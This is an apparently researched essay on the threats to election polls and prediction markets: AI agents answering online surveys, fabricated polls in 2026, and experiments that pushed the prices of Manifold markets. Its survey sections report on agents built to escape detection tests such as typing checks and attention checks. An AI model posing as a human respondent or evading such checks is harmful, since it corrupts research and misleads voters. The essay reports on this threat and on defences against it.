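Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) give the most reassuring estimate in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms and used an automated check for AI agents. It flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or less on every other platform. Even the flagged respondents were probably not modern AI. Their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. The flagged answers are more typical of older scripted bots, which have troubled online surveys for years.

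According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study, employs two of the authors and developed the check. In a trial, the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. However, only five agents produced those 125 surveys. Prolific had built one of the five to avoid detection, which makes the trial harder, but an agent built by someone else might still get through. The researchers found that the flagged answers were poor, which is also what they would find if the check caught crude bots and missed good agents. Westwood, who declined to work on the study, objects that outsiders cannot verify it because Prolific has not released the check.

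University researchers found higher rates of AI respondents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 tests to 211 people they supervised in person and to a range of AI agents. They kept the five tests that many agents but very few humans failed, then used them on seven platforms. The most effective test checked for typing patterns that people rarely produce.

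| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised humans | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

A failed test doesn't prove that an AI agent completed the survey. Nobody watched the online respondents, who may have looked up answers or pasted in text from elsewhere. The samples were also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 of 200 respondents, which is not significantly higher than the rate among the supervised humans. Many platforms next to each other in the table don't differ significantly either, though MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, is clearly worse than the rest.

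CloudResearch, the company behind Connect, has detected its first fully autonomous AI agents, Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived*, a post on the company's blog. They made up less than 0.1% of traffic on its platforms. Most were crude, but a handful were expensive and well built. Their share is about a hundred times lower than the 10.8% that failed a test on Connect. However, Robinson counts only cases where the company is confident that no human was involved, while the 10.8% can also include people who pasted in a chatbot's answers and some who used no AI.

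Respondents who get help from a chatbot are certainly more common than autonomous agents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025, before agents that operate a browser were widely available. They estimated that under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk had used a language model for at least one written answer. This is a serious problem for researchers who study what people write, but it matters less for an election poll, because someone who lets a chatbot write a paragraph can still choose her own candidate.

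The difficulty of telling agents from assisted humans also weakens the case for widespread contamination. In February 2026, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues warned that bots might already have entered one of their Prolific datasets (*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, PNAS). They based this partly on unusual response times. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that such times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted the criticism but showed on video that agents could complete experiments like theirs.

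Westwood and Samuel Frederick published a reply to the same February letter, arguing that contamination was "real and substantial". They had audited one platform by checking typing speed and pasting, which can also detect people using a chatbot. Rothschild and colleagues object that the reply omitted the questionnaire, the sampling method and the analysis. They also think its contamination rate is too high because the audit apparently took none of the usual steps to discourage chatbot use. Simply asking people not to use AI can help. When Xu and Malkin did this with 50 people on Prolific, they found no sign that any of them used it.

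Humans can also be false respondents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation of MTurk accounts with a history of poor answers, by CloudResearch cofounder Leib Litman and his colleagues. They showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant. The account holders gave the Indian name in 96% of cases, and video interviews confirmed that they were real people. A poll of American voters is no more accurate when its false respondents are people in another country rather than bots. The investigators also found people buying and selling MTurk account numbers on Facebook, so a manipulator may not have to create every account.

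Fully autonomous agents were probably still rare on the better panels in 2026. But these studies used ordinary research surveys that nobody had a political reason to distort, and none examined the sample behind a published election poll. They therefore can't show how many fake respondents a close election would attract. Even a 1% share of fakes moves a lead by about one point if they all support the same candidate.

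### Which defences still work

Standard attention checks no longer work against AI. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* that even small, freely available models passed the study's checks in every run. Harder checks are not a good solution because, as Westwood notes, they can exclude people with less education or weaker English and so bias the poll in another way.

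Tests based on how a respondent completes the survey do better. The five that Zhang and colleagues selected caught every agent that worked without human help and whose designer had not seen the survey, including six that independent experts had built to escape detection. The tests caught one commercial agent only two-thirds of the time when a person helped it. Another expert knew all the tests in advance and could practise on the survey. The tests never caught that expert's agent, although the expert did not try to pass one of the five, Google's reCAPTCHA.

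That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because nobody could make money that way. But the cost would not deter someone who wants to change a headline, since 31 fake responses would cost $193. Getting enough accounts into the sample and learning the tests beforehand would be harder.

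Agents can also be far cheaper to run than this. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested nine agents (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Three used free software on a single powerful desktop computer and cost only electricity to run. The other six cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. The researchers had not tuned them to escape detection, so a determined manipulator would probably do better.

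Written answers separated the agents from humans more clearly than timing or multiple-choice answers did. But that comparison used group averages, which don't show whether a pollster can identify each fake. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that identifying individual AI respondents is much harder. When an agent imitated a particular person throughout a survey, existing detectors of AI text did little better than chance. The researchers did better by looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as unusually uniform length. With 5% of humans wrongly flagged, their method caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors.

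A detector with those rates would remove about 75 real people and 9 fakes from the poll of 1,500 people with 31 fakes. The remaining 22 fakes would still reduce the 2-point lead to about 0.4 points. The method also needs several written answers from each respondent, and many election polls don't collect any.

None of these tests is likely to work for long without changes. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that each published set of tests shows the makers of agents what to fix, while detection removes the weak agents and leaves the strong ones. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, expect many preventive measures to work only temporarily unless researchers keep updating them. Andrew Gordon, the lead author of the Prolific study, told Retraction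 Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. A pollster can keep some tests secret and change them for every poll, but outsiders then can't judge how well they work, which is also Westwood's complaint about Prolific's check.

Identity checks should stay effective for longer, because they limit the number of accounts and do not depend on detecting AI. CloudResearch requires members of Connect to show government identification and match it with a selfie before they can take surveys. This makes it hard for one person to open 200 accounts, but a verified member can still sell her account or let an AI agent answer for her.

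Identity checks may also drive away some real people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers, political minorities and others with a reason to avoid registration to be the most likely to refuse. If the people who refuse make up 5% of voters and favor one candidate by 40 points more than everyone else does, losing them moves the lead by 2 points, unless the pollster can correct for their absence by giving more weight to similar respondents. In a poll of 1,500, about 31 fake respondents could cause the same shift.

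Random sampling is likely to protect polls the longest, because better AI does not help a manipulator get selected. But it has to replace cheap opt-in panels. Checking a panel against an occasional random sample would not reveal a 2-point manipulation, because two unmanipulated polls of 1,500 people can differ by as much as 7 points on the lead through chance alone.

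## The invented polls of August 2026 and what polls do to voters

Getting a few dozen AI respondents into a poll takes accounts, patience and some luck in being selected. It is easier to publish a poll and make up the results. In August 2026 a previously unknown firm, Median Strategies, did this for three American elections, and the mayor of Los Angeles repeated one of its results to voters.

Median first posted on X on 9 August, according to a summary of the Los Angeles Times' reporting that a forum user reposted in *Group Published Bogus Polls on Los Angeles and WI Races* (yesthatjallen, 2026). Median published results for the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the mayoral race in Los Angeles. In Los Angeles, the incumbent, Karen Bass, faced a November runoff against city council member Nithya Raman. Median gave Bass a lead of nearly 12 points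 and claimed to have questioned 560 voters, with a margin of error of 4.1 points.

That margin is correct for a sample of 560, but anyone with a calculator could work it out. The rest of the document should have raised doubts. According to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'*, the document was three pages long and had one sentence on methods. It attributed Bass's lead to people who had voted in the June primary for Spencer Pratt, a reality TV star endorsed by President Trump, claiming that 85.23% of them now backed her. Even if all 560 respondents had been Pratt voters, that figure would have had a margin of error of about three points, so the two decimal places were meaningless.

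Bass shared the poll on X as a sign that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The California Post and several local television and radio stations covered the poll. The Los Angeles Times kept asking Median about its work, and on 17 August the firm admitted that it had invented the results. It called itself a "short-term social experiment" on how polling information spreads without verification. Median withdrew everything it had published, and Bass deleted her post.

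Within days The Guardian identified the man behind Median as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects and averages polls, thought his explanation that it was an experiment might be an excuse Median came up with after several organisations had asked for details it could not supply.

### Did AI play any part?

Nobody has shown that Prakash used AI. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* treats the case as one of many AI-enabled fakes but gives no evidence for this. The podcast Strength In Numbers (2026) says more generally that AI tools can now produce a poll's paperwork and detailed tables with almost no effort, but someone could easily have written Median's three pages without them. In 2010, long before language models could write a press release, the political blog Daily Kos said that a firm called Research 2000 had supplied it with fraudulent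 polls. Traugott (2026) recalls in *Reading the 2026 Polls* that those releases included a methods section and a sample questionnaire.

Some companies, such as Aaru, openly sell simulated polls in which AI agents answer in place of people. Tangermann describes in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* how Axios presented Aaru's figures as the views of American adults and later had to add that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. FiftyPlusOne keeps such simulations out of its averages and explains the policy in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). Unlike Median, Aaru was not posing as a conventional pollster, but a reader who sees only a percentage in a news story can't tell whether it came from a survey, a simulation or a forgery.

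In an invented poll, the fakes' share, f, in the formula for fake inputs equals 1, so whoever invents the poll can choose the displacement. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, said in a statement on the case that no individuals had responded to any questions. Panel checks, typing tests and identity documents don't help because there are no respondents to test.

A pollster can also question real people and then change their answers. In the same week as Median's confession, a firm called The Public Sentiment Institute admitted doing this in Florida's primary for governor. It had counted some of Jay Collins's supporters as James Fishback's because it thought Collins's numbers looked too high. FiftyPlusOne found that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June, a day before the firm released a poll of the race that named no sponsor. Collins had been polling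 in the twenties before the change, and he finished in the mid-twenties, so the original data were about right. Fishback got 10%.

Changing an answer shifts the lead twice as much as adding a fake respondent, because one candidate loses a supporter and the other gains one. In a poll of 1,500 people with a 2-point lead, changing 16 answers puts the trailing candidate ahead, while doing so with fake respondents takes 31.

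### Who checked and who did not

Median had 21 followers on X, so nearly all of its readers found the poll through others. Pratt, who didn't believe the poll, brought it one of its largest audiences. He shared the California Post's article to mock the idea that his voters would support Bass, and by the following Monday his post had 5,000 reposts and 38,000 likes. These figures don't show how many people believed the poll, and many of those who liked the post were presumably laughing at the number too.

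Repetition also made the poll look better supported. Bass's spokesman told CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, that the campaign's leaders had reviewed the memo and judged it legitimate because several news outlets had reported it. But those outlets all relied on Median, so the campaign was counting one source several times, an error known as correlation neglect. Bass's staff could have found the common source by asking a reporter what he had checked.

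The large polling averages did better. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) account, reports that the New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne all left Median out. The Times and FiftyPlusOne had asked the firm for more information and got no reply. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, had noticed that the Wisconsin release omitted the source of its voter list and the name of the company that contacted part of the sample.

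This split between national and local organisations makes sense. Traugott points out that large newspapers often have their own polling expert, while local outlets do not. A local station also has few genuine polls of a mayor's race to compare a new one with. But the Times stopped Median simply by sending an email that went unanswered, which any newsroom could have done.

The correction came about a week after Median's first posts, much faster than Amazon usually deletes bought reviews. But it depended on reporters who kept asking, and CalMatters notes that Median might never have confessed otherwise.

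Bettors seem to have given the poll little weight. Kalshi, a prediction market, said that its markets "barely reacted", and the AP found that the price of a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. Kalshi has an interest in presenting its prices as hard to distort, but the small rise mostly supports its claim. The Wisconsin release moved prices even less, but that doesn't show good judgement, because traders already agreed with it.

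### A false poll that matched the true ones

In Wisconsin, Median showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won the primary by half a point. Genuine polls also had Crowley far behind, and Kalshi's traders gave him little chance, so the size of Median's error alone doesn't show that its poll was forged.

How far a forgery moves a signal can be very different from how far the signal is from the truth. Suppose four honest polls had given Hong an average lead of 18 points. Adding Median's 23 would have raised the average by one point, to 19, but the honest average would already have been wrong by 18.5. The forgery would have done most of its harm by making the consensus look better supported, as if a fifth team had found the same thing.

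A forger who copies the consensus is therefore hard to catch by comparing his results with other polls. He looks competent if the consensus is right, and even if it is wrong, he has only made the same mistake as everyone else. The comparison works better against a forger who wants to change how people see the race, because his numbers have to differ from other polls. But it would also have cast suspicion on an honest pollster who found Crowley level with Hong, the one result that would have been correct.

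### A forger who answered the questions

Median failed the aggregators' checks because it didn't try to pass them. Radcliffe told the AP in August that a firm could have invented plausible answers to her questions. Another firm, Wedgewood Polls, was already inventing such answers.

Wedgewood had appeared in June 2026. When FiftyPlusOne asked who ran it, the firm gave two names. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that they reviewed the firm's methods in detail and independently confirmed that one of the two people had worked in polling. The New York Times asked about the firm's staff, sampling, weighting and funding, and got an answer to every question. Greene (2026) reports in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* that the Times cited about 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October. Newsweek, MS NOW and Politico also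 used the firm's numbers.

On 15 October Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne a file of fake raw survey data. Five days later FiftyPlusOne sent the firm the findings of an investigation and asked for comment. Wedgewood responded by publicly stating that nearly all of its data was false and that it had been testing how easily an invented firm could win acceptance. It claimed that one poll, in Nebraska, was genuine. Supporters had paid for that poll, and Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, reports that they included the head of data science at a rival polling aggregator.

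The same kind of check that kept Median out let Wedgewood in for about four months. For the last two of those months, everyone involved knew from the Median case that somebody might make up a poll.

### What polls do to turnout and to votes

A false lead in a poll could help a candidate by drawing voters to the apparent winner (the bandwagon effect), or hurt her if her supporters decide she doesn't need their votes. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on elections and prediction markets, reviews the evidence and concludes that both effects are usually small. Its author discloses consulting income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, and so has some reason to find published odds harmless. But the research the essay relies on is about elections, not markets.

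The most relevant studies for a fake poll are the large field experiments by Gerber and co-authors, who showed voters different poll results before real elections. People who saw a closer poll came to believe the race was closer, but they were hardly more likely to vote. Their beliefs changed, so the small effect on turnout can't be because they ignored or disbelieved the poll.

A simple calculation suggests why the new belief made no difference. Suppose that in an election with a million voters, a candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. The chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 in 200,000. If a new poll narrows the range to between 48% and 52%, the chance rises fivefold, to about 1 in 40,000. That is still far too low to persuade someone to vote, and people who vote out of duty or habit have no reason to consider the odds.

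Enos and Fowler tested the same idea in about the most favourable conditions possible. A race for the Massachusetts state legislature had ended in an exact tie, and the law required a new election. Before it, they told a randomly chosen group of voters how close the first had been. This barely changed turnout. However, many voters in the comparison group may already have known why they were voting again, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of learning about the tie. Gerber and co-authors' experiments avoid this problem because the researchers could see beliefs change.

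A study of Swiss referendums found a somewhat larger effect. Turnout rose by a few percentage points when heavily publicised polls showed a close contest. Publicity may explain the difference. A poll result shown to one voter changes only what she knows, but a widely reported one can also start conversations and make campaigners work harder. If so, the experiments understate the effect a widely reported false poll could have, and a fake seen by only a few thousand people would have much less effect than the Swiss figure suggests.

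A change in turnout alters the result only when it differs between the two sides. If a close poll brings out both sides equally, the winner stays the same. Suppose two candidates have equal support and half of each side normally votes. If a false lead persuades one in fifty of the apparent leader's usual voters to stay at home, her side's turnout falls from 50% to 49% and she loses by about one point. Publishing a large false lead could therefore hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

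None of these studies measured whether voters switched candidates. A switch matters more than an abstention, since one voter in a hundred moving from the trailing candidate to the leader widens the gap by two points. Free Systems argues that large shifts like this are unlikely because American elections are fairly stable. If many voters switched to whoever seemed to be ahead, small early leads would regularly turn into landslides.

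The argument is persuasive for a general election, where most people choose by party, but much weaker for a primary. Primary candidates share a party and often many policies, so a voter gives up less by switching. In a race with three or more candidates, she may also have a practical reason to switch, because if her favourite is at 8%, voting for her second choice may be the only way to affect the result. A false poll that puts a candidate in single digits could therefore make the candidate's real support collapse, even among voters who don't care about being on the winning side.

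Wisconsin is slight evidence against a strong bandwagon effect. Hong led in the polls and the betting, and the Median poll put her further ahead than ever. A strong bandwagon effect should have helped her win, but she lost. It's only one race, though, and nobody can say how she would have done if the polls had shown a tie. Some of her supporters may have stayed home because they thought she had already won.

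### Donors, reporters and candidates

Most voters glance at polls or never see them. Donors, reporters and campaign staff study them to decide where to put money and attention, so a false poll can do harm without directly changing any voter's mind. Mark Baldassare, who directs surveys at the Public Policy Institute of California, complained to CalMatters that powerful donors use polls to guide which candidates they support.

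Wedgewood may have caused this kind of harm in Michigan. Jackson (2026) reports in *Michigan pollsters react to fake polling scandal* that in June Wedgewood published a poll putting Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, in single digits in the Democratic primary for the US Senate. McMorrow later said that her fundraising "dried up" after the poll appeared and that reporters started calling about her leaving the race. She dropped out before the primary. Roth Smith (2026), a professional pollster, writes in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* that such polls derail campaigns.

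But several other firms also showed McMorrow well behind, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data* (2026). If donors had already seen those results, many would have left anyway, and the fake poll made little difference. If Wedgewood was the first to show her so far behind, its poll may have started the decline that later polls measured. Her account is sincere, and she saw the donations stop, but she cannot know what donors would have done without the poll. Comparing daily donation records with the dates of all the polls would give a better answer.

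Either way, a correction can't repair this kind of damage. When Wedgewood confessed in October, the aggregators deleted its polls and their averages recovered at once, though the primary was over by then. A star rating can gradually recover as honest reviews come in, but a candidate who has withdrawn stays out, so a displacement's effects can last much longer than the displacement itself.

### Which checks would have worked

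Professional standards mostly ask pollsters to disclose what they did. Traugott lists what a reader should be able to find out:

- who paid for the poll
- which population it covers and how the pollster drew the sample
- how many people answered, when, and by what means
- how the pollster weighted the answers
- the questionnaire itself

AAPOR's code of ethics requires its members to release information of this kind, and its Transparency Initiative recognises organisations that do so routinely. These rules make honest polls easier to judge, and they expose someone as careless as Median, but they don't prove that any interviews took place. A forger can write a good methods section as easily as a false result, and AI makes this easier still.

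Questions are more useful when someone other than the pollster can answer them. Most firms buy lists of voters and hire another company to send the texts or run the online panel. A journalist who knows the suppliers' names can ask them whether the job took place. To pass that check, a forger would need an accomplice or a second fake company. FiftyPlusOne was asking for the right details when it noticed that Median had named no suppliers. It also went beyond Wedgewood's own account by checking the firm's staff, but a man's real experience in polling doesn't show that his current poll is real.

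Raw data is a stronger test than a methods statement because thousands of individual answers have to be consistent with each other. It apparently helped expose Wedgewood. EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026) reports that all 511 respondent numbers in a Mississippi file had nine digits, which is suspicious if genuine numbers vary in length. But a forger who reads about this clue can avoid it next time, and could also have AI personas fill in the file. Westwood's experiment showed how consistent their answers can be. Aggregators would do better to get the data directly from the company that collected it.

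Averaging limits the damage from a fake poll that gets through, but only where there are enough honest polls to dilute it. A poll that is 12 points off moves a twelve-poll average by one point and a three-poll average by four. Primaries and local races have the fewest polls, and both Median and Wedgewood chose several such races. An aggregator could wait for a new firm to build a record before counting its results in these races. That would have kept out Wedgewood's early polls, but it would also hurt honest new firms, which often pay for their first few surveys themselves to build a reputation.

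FiftyPlusOne bans people as well as firms. When it expelled The Public Sentiment Institute, it extended the ban to any future company that the two men behind it might found or manage. This stops a known offender from returning under a new name, but it doesn't work against an anonymous website like Median's.

The legal response has been more limited. Bass's campaign called for the prosecution of "bad faith attempts to influence elections", but a prosecutor would need a law that covers such conduct, and American courts protect much false political speech. Fraud is easier to prove when a forger has taken money for a survey he never carried out. In October the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, warned stations against airing fake polls (Chastain, 2026, *FCC Warns Broadcasters Against Airing Fake Polls After Pollster Admits Fabricating Data*). Its authority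 covers the television and radio stations that repeated Median's numbers, but not newspapers, websites or accounts on X.

Before the Median case, Free Systems had proposed that regulators treat deliberate distortion of election betting prices as market manipulation, even when the aim is to sway opinion rather than make money. Such a rule could cover someone who published a fake poll to move a price. It would be hard to apply to Prakash, who told NPR, in Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, that nobody had placed any bets on the races. Kalshi reviewed his account and found no such bets.

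## An experiment that pushed the prices of 817 prediction markets

Median's fake polls could change the betting odds only by persuading traders, and few traders reacted. A manipulator can also change the odds directly, by buying contracts until the price reaches the number he wants. If the new price is wrong, he has overpaid, and anyone who notices can profit by trading against him. Economists disagree about how fast this trading corrects the price, and therefore about how many people a false price can mislead.

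### How a program sets a price

Manifold is a website where users create prediction markets on almost any question. Users can trade at any time with a program called an automated market maker, whereas buyers in many other prediction markets have to wait for a seller. The program holds a stock of yes-shares, which pay 1 unit of currency each if the event happens, and no-shares, which pay 1 unit each if it doesn't. When the program holds y yes-shares and n no-shares, the price of a yes-share is n/(n + y). With 100 of each, the price is 0.50, or 50%.

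One yes-share and one no-share together always pay 1 unit, so the program can turn every unit it receives into one share of each kind. When someone spends x units on yes-shares, the program adds x shares of each kind to its stock, then gives the buyer yes-shares until the product of the two stocks returns to its previous value, here 100 × 100 = 10,000. The program now has more no-shares and fewer yes-shares than before, so the price of a yes-share has risen.

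To move the price from 50% to 55%, the buyer has to leave the program with about 110.6 no-shares and 90.5 yes-shares. This costs him 10.6 units, and he gets 20.1 yes-shares. The same push would have cost twice as much if the program had started with 200 shares of each kind, so the price is cheaper to move in a thin market, one with small reserves. The cost also depends on the starting price. If the reserves still multiply to 10,000 but the price is already 90%, pushing it to 95% costs 136 units, because few yes-shares are left.

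The manipulator should expect to lose much less than he spends. If the event's true chance is 50%, his 20.1 shares are worth 10.05 units on average, so his expected loss is only half a unit. Other traders have little incentive to correct such a small push. A trader who pushes the price back to 50% can expect to gain that half unit, but she has to stake about 9.5 units until the event is decided, with a 50% chance of losing them.

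### What happened to the 817 prices

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report the first large field experiment on the question. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they traded on Manifold, which had around 10,000 active users and ran on a currency called mana that users bought at 100 to the dollar. Users could not change mana back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity at the same rate, and the site ranked them by their earnings. These incentives seem to have produced sensible prices, since events that Manifold's markets put at 40% happened about 40% of the time.

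The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought yes-shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought no-shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. The most common subject was AI, followed by American politics.

Researchers who study real manipulation attempts have to guess what the price would have done otherwise. Random assignment makes that unnecessary. The gap between the raised and the lowered markets started at 10 points and fell to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Most of the first month's recovery therefore came in the first week. Because the gap combines pushes in opposite directions, the average market was displaced by half as much, 5 points at first and 2.8 after 60 days.

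The 60-day figure is the least precise, because prices had two months to move for other reasons. Its 95% confidence interval is wide but well above zero, from about 2.9 to 8.2 points. The figure also includes 46 markets whose questions had already been answered, where no effect of the push could have remained. Without them, the gap was 5.9 points. Dropping markets on related questions, in case a trade in one had affected another, did not change the one-week result.

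### Why prices came only part of the way back

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the partial recovery with a model in which each trader has her own estimate of the event's probability and dislikes risk. She buys yes-shares if the price is below her estimate and no-shares if it is above. When a manipulator pushes the price up, traders who hold yes-shares want fewer of them and traders who hold no-shares want more. Those whose estimates lie between the old price and the new one switch sides. All of these trades push the price back down.

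Traders don't push the price all the way back, because each trader has limited money and stops buying before the price reaches her own estimate. In a simulation with 11 traders, whose estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the price recovered only about 40% of a 5-point push. With 61 traders, it recovered 82%.

Traders may also learn from the price, which can make a push last. In the model, a trader who thinks an event has probability π and sees a price of p can revise her estimate to λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ is her reader weight. If λ is 1, she accepts the false price completely and has no reason to trade against it, so the price doesn't recover at all. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 reduces the recovery among 11 traders from 40% to 33%, a much smaller change than adding 50 traders makes.

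An even simpler explanation for some of the persistence is that a price doesn't move if nobody trades. In the plan for a later experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi mention that only 104 of the markets they had pushed, roughly one in five, had any trades in the previous 24 hours. The other prices may have stayed wrong largely because nobody was paying attention to them.

### Which markets resisted

The recovery after one week varied in the way the model predicts:

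| Feature of the market | Share of the push undone, markets with the feature | Share undone, other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The same question was on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Metaculus is another forecasting site, so traders could compare the Manifold price with an outside estimate. Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference in the last row is not significant even at the 10% level. The researchers also did not assign these features at random. For example, questions that appear on Metaculus may be easier to judge, so their prices might have recovered even without the outside estimate. But all five differences are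 in the same direction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, only 37% of the push disappeared within a week.

Traders might correct prices faster when they are trading with real money. Manifold briefly ran markets in a second currency, sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed the prices of 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They used 4-point pushes this time, because an early version of their paper was already circulating and repeated 5-point jumps might have looked suspicious. The gap between raised and lowered markets fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days. Manifold then closed the sweepcash markets, which ended the experiment.

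That is a recovery of about 42%, faster than the 25% in a week across all the mana markets. But the sweepcash markets were also busier, and prices in mana markets with recent trading recovered by 51%. Redeemable money therefore doesn't seem to have made much difference by itself, although 110 markets are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The markets in both experiments were tiny. In the main experiment, they averaged 27 traders and about $19 in total volume by the time the researchers traded. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points, which excluded the deepest ones. Even when a push from 50% cost the full $2, a trader who reversed it could expect to earn only about 10 cents, so it's not surprising that few people did.

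The size of the push may matter too. A move from 50% to 55% looks like an ordinary change of opinion, while a much larger one gives people a reason to check. In an informal test on Manifold, someone spent about $2 of mana to push a market from 4% to 95%, and the price was back at 4% within 40 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi tried only one size of push per experiment, so they can't say how large a push can be before people stop believing it. They suspect their results understate the danger, because they traded only once in each market and a real manipulator could trade again whenever the price began to recover.

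### The case that markets correct themselves

Before this experiment, most of the evidence suggested that manipulation fails. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a laboratory test by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so their combined information identified the correct amount. Some traders then received a bonus for a higher median price. Their attempts to raise it failed because the other traders knew the pressure would be upward and allowed for it.

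In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked people with no information of their own to guess an asset's value by watching a market. Some of the traders earned more if these observers guessed a particular value, whether or not it was correct. Those traders tried to manipulate the price, but the observers' guesses were as accurate as when no traders had this incentive.

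*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. They do know the target's likely average, so they subtract the average push from the price. If they expect a push of 5 points and the manipulator makes one of 8, only the unexpected 3 points can mislead them, and on other occasions the push will be smaller than they expect.

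The unexpected part also gives traders who know the true odds a chance to profit, which makes it worth spending time and money to find those odds out. Hanson makes the same case in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, which treats manipulators as one kind of "noise trader", meaning someone whose trades have nothing to do with what the asset is worth. If everyone else's trades stay the same, a manipulator's purchase makes the price less accurate. But when informed traders expect manipulators in a market, more of these traders join it, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without manipulation.

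This is an advantage of markets over star ratings. A trader who suspects a false price can earn money by correcting it, whereas a shopper who suspects fake reviews can only trust the rating less. However, the argument assumes that the profit is large enough to pay for the research, and ten cents would not pay for much.

Two field experiments also support the optimists. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, report 11 planned trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, before the 2000 presidential election. A digit of the Dow Jones share index determined the direction of each trade, so the trades contained no information about the candidates. They took place in the evening, when few others were watching, and totalled $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. On average, the price of the contract rose by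 4% in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa exchange had two linked markets, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's share of the vote. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, the price in the other hardly moved, which suggests that people did not mistake the trade for news. When they traded in both, as someone with inside information probably would, the effect lasted longer, about a day. With only 11 trades, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

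In his 1998 racetrack experiment, Camerer placed large bets on particular horses, cancelled them before the race, and compared the odds with those of similar horses he had not bet on. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect had vanished within about 20. The final odds on the two sets of horses were almost identical.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Racetrack odds depend on how the money is divided between the horses, so cancelling a bet automatically removes its direct effect. The experiment found that other bettors did not follow the false bets, but it can't show how long the odds would have stayed wrong if the money had remained, as it did on Manifold. Bettors also see many similar races and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, which makes false odds easier to recognise.

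### When correction fails

These results differ mostly because of who else was in the market. The Iowa exchange had about a thousand active investors, who could compare its prices with frequent opinion polls. On Manifold, most of the pushed markets had no trades in the previous day, and fewer than one in ten had a matching question on Metaculus. Thin markets are vulnerable because a small sum moves the price and the change tends to last.

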